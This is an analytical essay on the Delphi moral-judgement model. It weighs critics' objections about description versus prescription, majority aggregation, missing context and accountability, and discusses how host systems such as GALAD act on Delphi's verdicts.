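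Survey researchers don't correct their respondents' moral opinions, but three of Delphi's creators marked some of its answers as "approximately correct", according to the preprint of *A Word on Machine Ethics*. One of these answers was that you shouldn't drink coffee if you're pregnant. Medical opinion is divided on moderate coffee drinking in pregnancy, and the three had no stated medical training. The preprint also notes that the Delphi team's plan for a machine ethics system ended with a stage called "Judge". The conference version omits both points, but the first is a good one, because marking an answer correct requires a standard, and here the standard seems to have been the researchers' own opinion.

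Jiang and colleagues concede that they built Delphi from descriptive claims but evaluated it by prescriptive standards, such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They accept that these standards exclude some people's views, such as support for slavery.

Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* gives an example where description and prescription differ. Delphi labelled telling a Christian that God does not exist "okay" and telling a Muslim the same thing "wrong". If American crowdworkers find it ruder to say this to a Muslim, the answers accurately describe their opinion. But Liwei Jiang, the lead author, found the difference unacceptable because the project is meant to make AI more inclusive.

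Some of AI2's repairs made Delphi a better description of moral opinion. Almost everyone thinks genocide is wrong however happy it makes people, so Delphi's original answer was a bad prediction. But a repair that removes a prejudice the annotators actually hold makes the description less accurate. Such a repair may be justified, particularly in a model that will influence other systems, but the justification is moral, so AI2 can't defend the repair by comparing Delphi to a neutral survey.

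### What the judgements are about

Talat and colleagues also object that many of Delphi's judgements aren't about morality. It answers "you shouldn't" to drinking coffee while pregnant, which is a question of health, and to drinking coffee as a Mormon, which is a question of religious rules. The word "should" is also ambiguous. "Should I do my homework?" can be about what I want, what would serve my goals or what the rules require, and only the last could be an ethical question.

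In its defence, the team argues in the 2025 article that moral psychologists have found no coherent line between morality and social convention. This is a fair answer for table manners but less convincing for health advice, because someone who ignores it may harm nobody else.

The example about Mormons shows that even if Delphi's answer is only a description, it can be unclear whose norm it describes. A crowdworker who isn't Mormon and sees nothing wrong with coffee might still write that Mormons shouldn't drink it, describing the church's rule rather than expressing a personal judgement. Delphi's answer doesn't distinguish between the two. Training Delphi to also output the Social Chemistry workers' labels for morality, manners or advice would have answered part of the objection.

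Critics complain that Delphi lacks context because it judges only a few words that stand in for a situation, and those words can be ambiguous. One of the Delphi team's own examples, "stabbing someone with a cheeseburger", could mean that the cheeseburger is the weapon or that the victim is holding it. More fundamentally, Talat and colleagues doubt that anyone could say what a representative sample of moral situations would look like, or which details a description must include. The philosopher Patricia Churchland, who tried the demonstration, was somewhat impressed by its answers but knew that a human ethicist would ask for more information first.

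Jiang and colleagues largely accept this as a limitation. The open problems they list include handling longer situations and processing images and sound as well as text. ClarifyDelphi later addressed part of the limitation by asking for missing facts.

More text may not be enough for a robot or a game-playing agent. Talat and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper. If such differences are common, a model trained on written judgements predicts what people say about a described situation, which may not be what they would do, or want a machine to do, when actually facing it.

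### Many opinions and one answer

Talat and colleagues argue that Delphi's designers treat morality like guessing the weight of an ox. In a contest that the statistician Francis Galton described in 1907, the average guess was very close to the ox's true weight. Moral questions, unlike the ox's weight, have no answer that anyone can check, and the average opinion often just reflects the status quo. Majorities once accepted slavery, and in parts of Europe a majority still holds hostile views of Roma people. Societies revise such views through argument and dissent, but a model's verdict leaves no room for either, and the critics call the result "populism without democracy".

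Jiang and colleagues use a similar example, guessing the number of marbles in a jar, for the opposite purpose. They don't take a side on whether there are objective moral truths. They suggest that if there are, combining many people's judgements might bring us closer to them, and that if there are none, people still construct a morality from those judgements.

The marbles example works only if people's errors point in different directions and so cancel out. A shared prejudice doesn't cancel out. Suppose 60% of crowdworkers share a prejudice, and the majority of a random group of them decides each label.

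| Workers per label | Chance of a prejudiced label |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 101 | 98% |

When a prejudice is common, asking more people makes the prejudiced answer more certain. The Delphi team cites Rawls's later view that principles must sometimes overrule common judgements because it addresses this problem.

Most labels in the Norm Bank come from one worker, so the combining mostly happens during training. Talat and colleagues give the usual training objective, which penalises a model according to how little probability it assigned to the label that a person actually chose. Suppose that 70% of people would label an action "good" and 30% "bad", and that the model gives "good" a probability of p. The average penalty is

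penalty = −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

This is lowest when p is 0.7. A perfectly trained model would therefore preserve the disagreement in its probabilities. The disagreement disappears only when the program outputs just the most probable label, which turns a 70% majority into an unqualified "it's good".

A model can still reflect conflicting opinions after training, but not through a single label. Delphi's probabilities were poor estimates of how many people approve, at least in the scenarios from Jin and colleagues. A system that uses Delphi would need to check these probabilities against people's actual ratings before treating them as a description of public opinion.

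The critics also argue that a description of moral opinion can be expected to include diverse views, but a system of norms built from conflicting judgements contradicts itself. The diversity that the team praised in its data would then be a defect. Jiang and colleagues call this argument "philosophically mistaken". They say that a finished moral theory has to be consistent, but its starting points don't have to be. Scientists also begin with conflicting measurements, and the method of reflective equilibrium exists to reconcile conflicting judgements.

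This is a good defence of collecting inconsistent judgements but a weaker defence of using Delphi's outputs, because Delphi has no step that reconciles them, as the team acknowledges. A philosopher can take the outputs as raw material and reconcile them afterwards, but a host system that acts on each output as it arrives uses it as if it came from a finished theory.

### When a program acts on the verdict

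A survey result has no consequences until someone decides what to do about it. In a host system, that decision is part of the program. For an agent that avoids whatever Delphi labels bad, the reasoning is:

1. Most annotators would call this action bad.
2. The agent should avoid what most annotators would call bad.
3. The agent should therefore avoid this action.

Delphi supplies only a prediction of moral opinion, which can be purely descriptive. The developer supplies the prescription, usually as a formula. GALAD's rule gives a training example less weight the more probable the label "bad" is, and the story generator's rule keeps the sentence with the highest score. Delphi can therefore remain a descriptive model inside a host system that prescribes, but the developer can't defend the host's behaviour by pointing out that Delphi only describes.

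The team's limit on Delphi's use does not resolve this. Jiang and colleagues write that Delphi should not serve as a moral authority or a source of advice for people, but they envisage it supporting other AI systems. Metz reports a similar ambition from 2021, an ethical framework that developers could install in any online service, robot or vehicle. The limit protects people who might follow bad advice. But the use the team recommends is more prescriptive than the one it forbids, because a person can ignore advice, while the story generator always uses Delphi's scores.

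Jiang and colleagues add that humans, not algorithms, should decide whether, when and how to apply Delphi's moral sense in automated decisions. In the story generator, GALAD and ClarifyDelphi's training, people made that decision once, when they designed the program, and nobody reviewed the individual verdicts. The team also suggests that Delphi could raise an alarm when, for example, someone uses a system to call for violence. This use fits the limit much better, because the verdict would serve as a report that people would probably object, and a person who can look at the case would prescribe what to do.

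Where no person is involved, the argument depends on whether its second line is reasonable. Fraser and colleagues doubt that it generally is. They ask what a machine should do if 70% of annotators think an action is right and 30% think it is wrong. They also point to the Moral Machine study, in which most participants would rather have a self-driving car hit overweight people than athletes. This finding describes people's moral views, but hardly anyone would want a manufacturer to program that preference into a car.

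The second line is much easier to defend for manners. Whether a remark is rude depends largely on whether people find it rude, so a chatbot that follows the majority is responding to the relevant fact. But majority opinion doesn't determine whether homeless people have a right to own property. Olson makes a similar distinction in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*. An agent has to learn social norms from other people because they change, but it should grasp basic moral norms without such evidence. Olson writes that a purely descriptive system has to "get lucky" with the ethics of its inputs.

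A developer could use Delphi for questions of tone and etiquette, and fixed rules for questions of rights and serious harm. But Delphi's class label doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of question, so the host system would need another way to do so.

### Who answers for a verdict

A person who makes a moral judgement can be asked to defend it. Talat and colleagues argue that no one is answerable in this way for Delphi's judgements. The crowdworkers judged other situations, and they neither know nor control how the model recombines their answers. The developers can reply that the verdict describes other people's views, not their own. The verdict looks like public opinion, but no particular person holds it or has to justify it.

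European data protection law gives people a right to challenge some automated decisions that affect them. The critics warn that this right would be hard to use if a moral prediction sat under several layers of software in an autonomous system. In GALAD, Delphi scored the training examples before the agent played any game, so when the agent avoids an action, there is no judgement of that action to inspect. This hardly matters in a game, but the same method could train a program that handles benefit claims.

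As an alternative, Talat and colleagues suggest building safety in directly. A seat belt prevents injuries without understanding ethics, and engineers can likewise hold many AI systems to guidelines without having them judge right and wrong. This is good advice when the developer knows the danger in advance, as when limiting a delivery robot's top speed. It helps less with a chatbot, because users can raise any subject and some prediction of what people would find objectionable is hard to avoid.

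A developer who uses Delphi could make its verdicts easier to challenge by calling it while the system is running, not only in training. The system could then log each verdict with the exact text Delphi judged and the name of the person responsible for the rule that determined the system's response to it. Someone whose request the system refused would at least have a specific judgement to dispute and a person to dispute it with.
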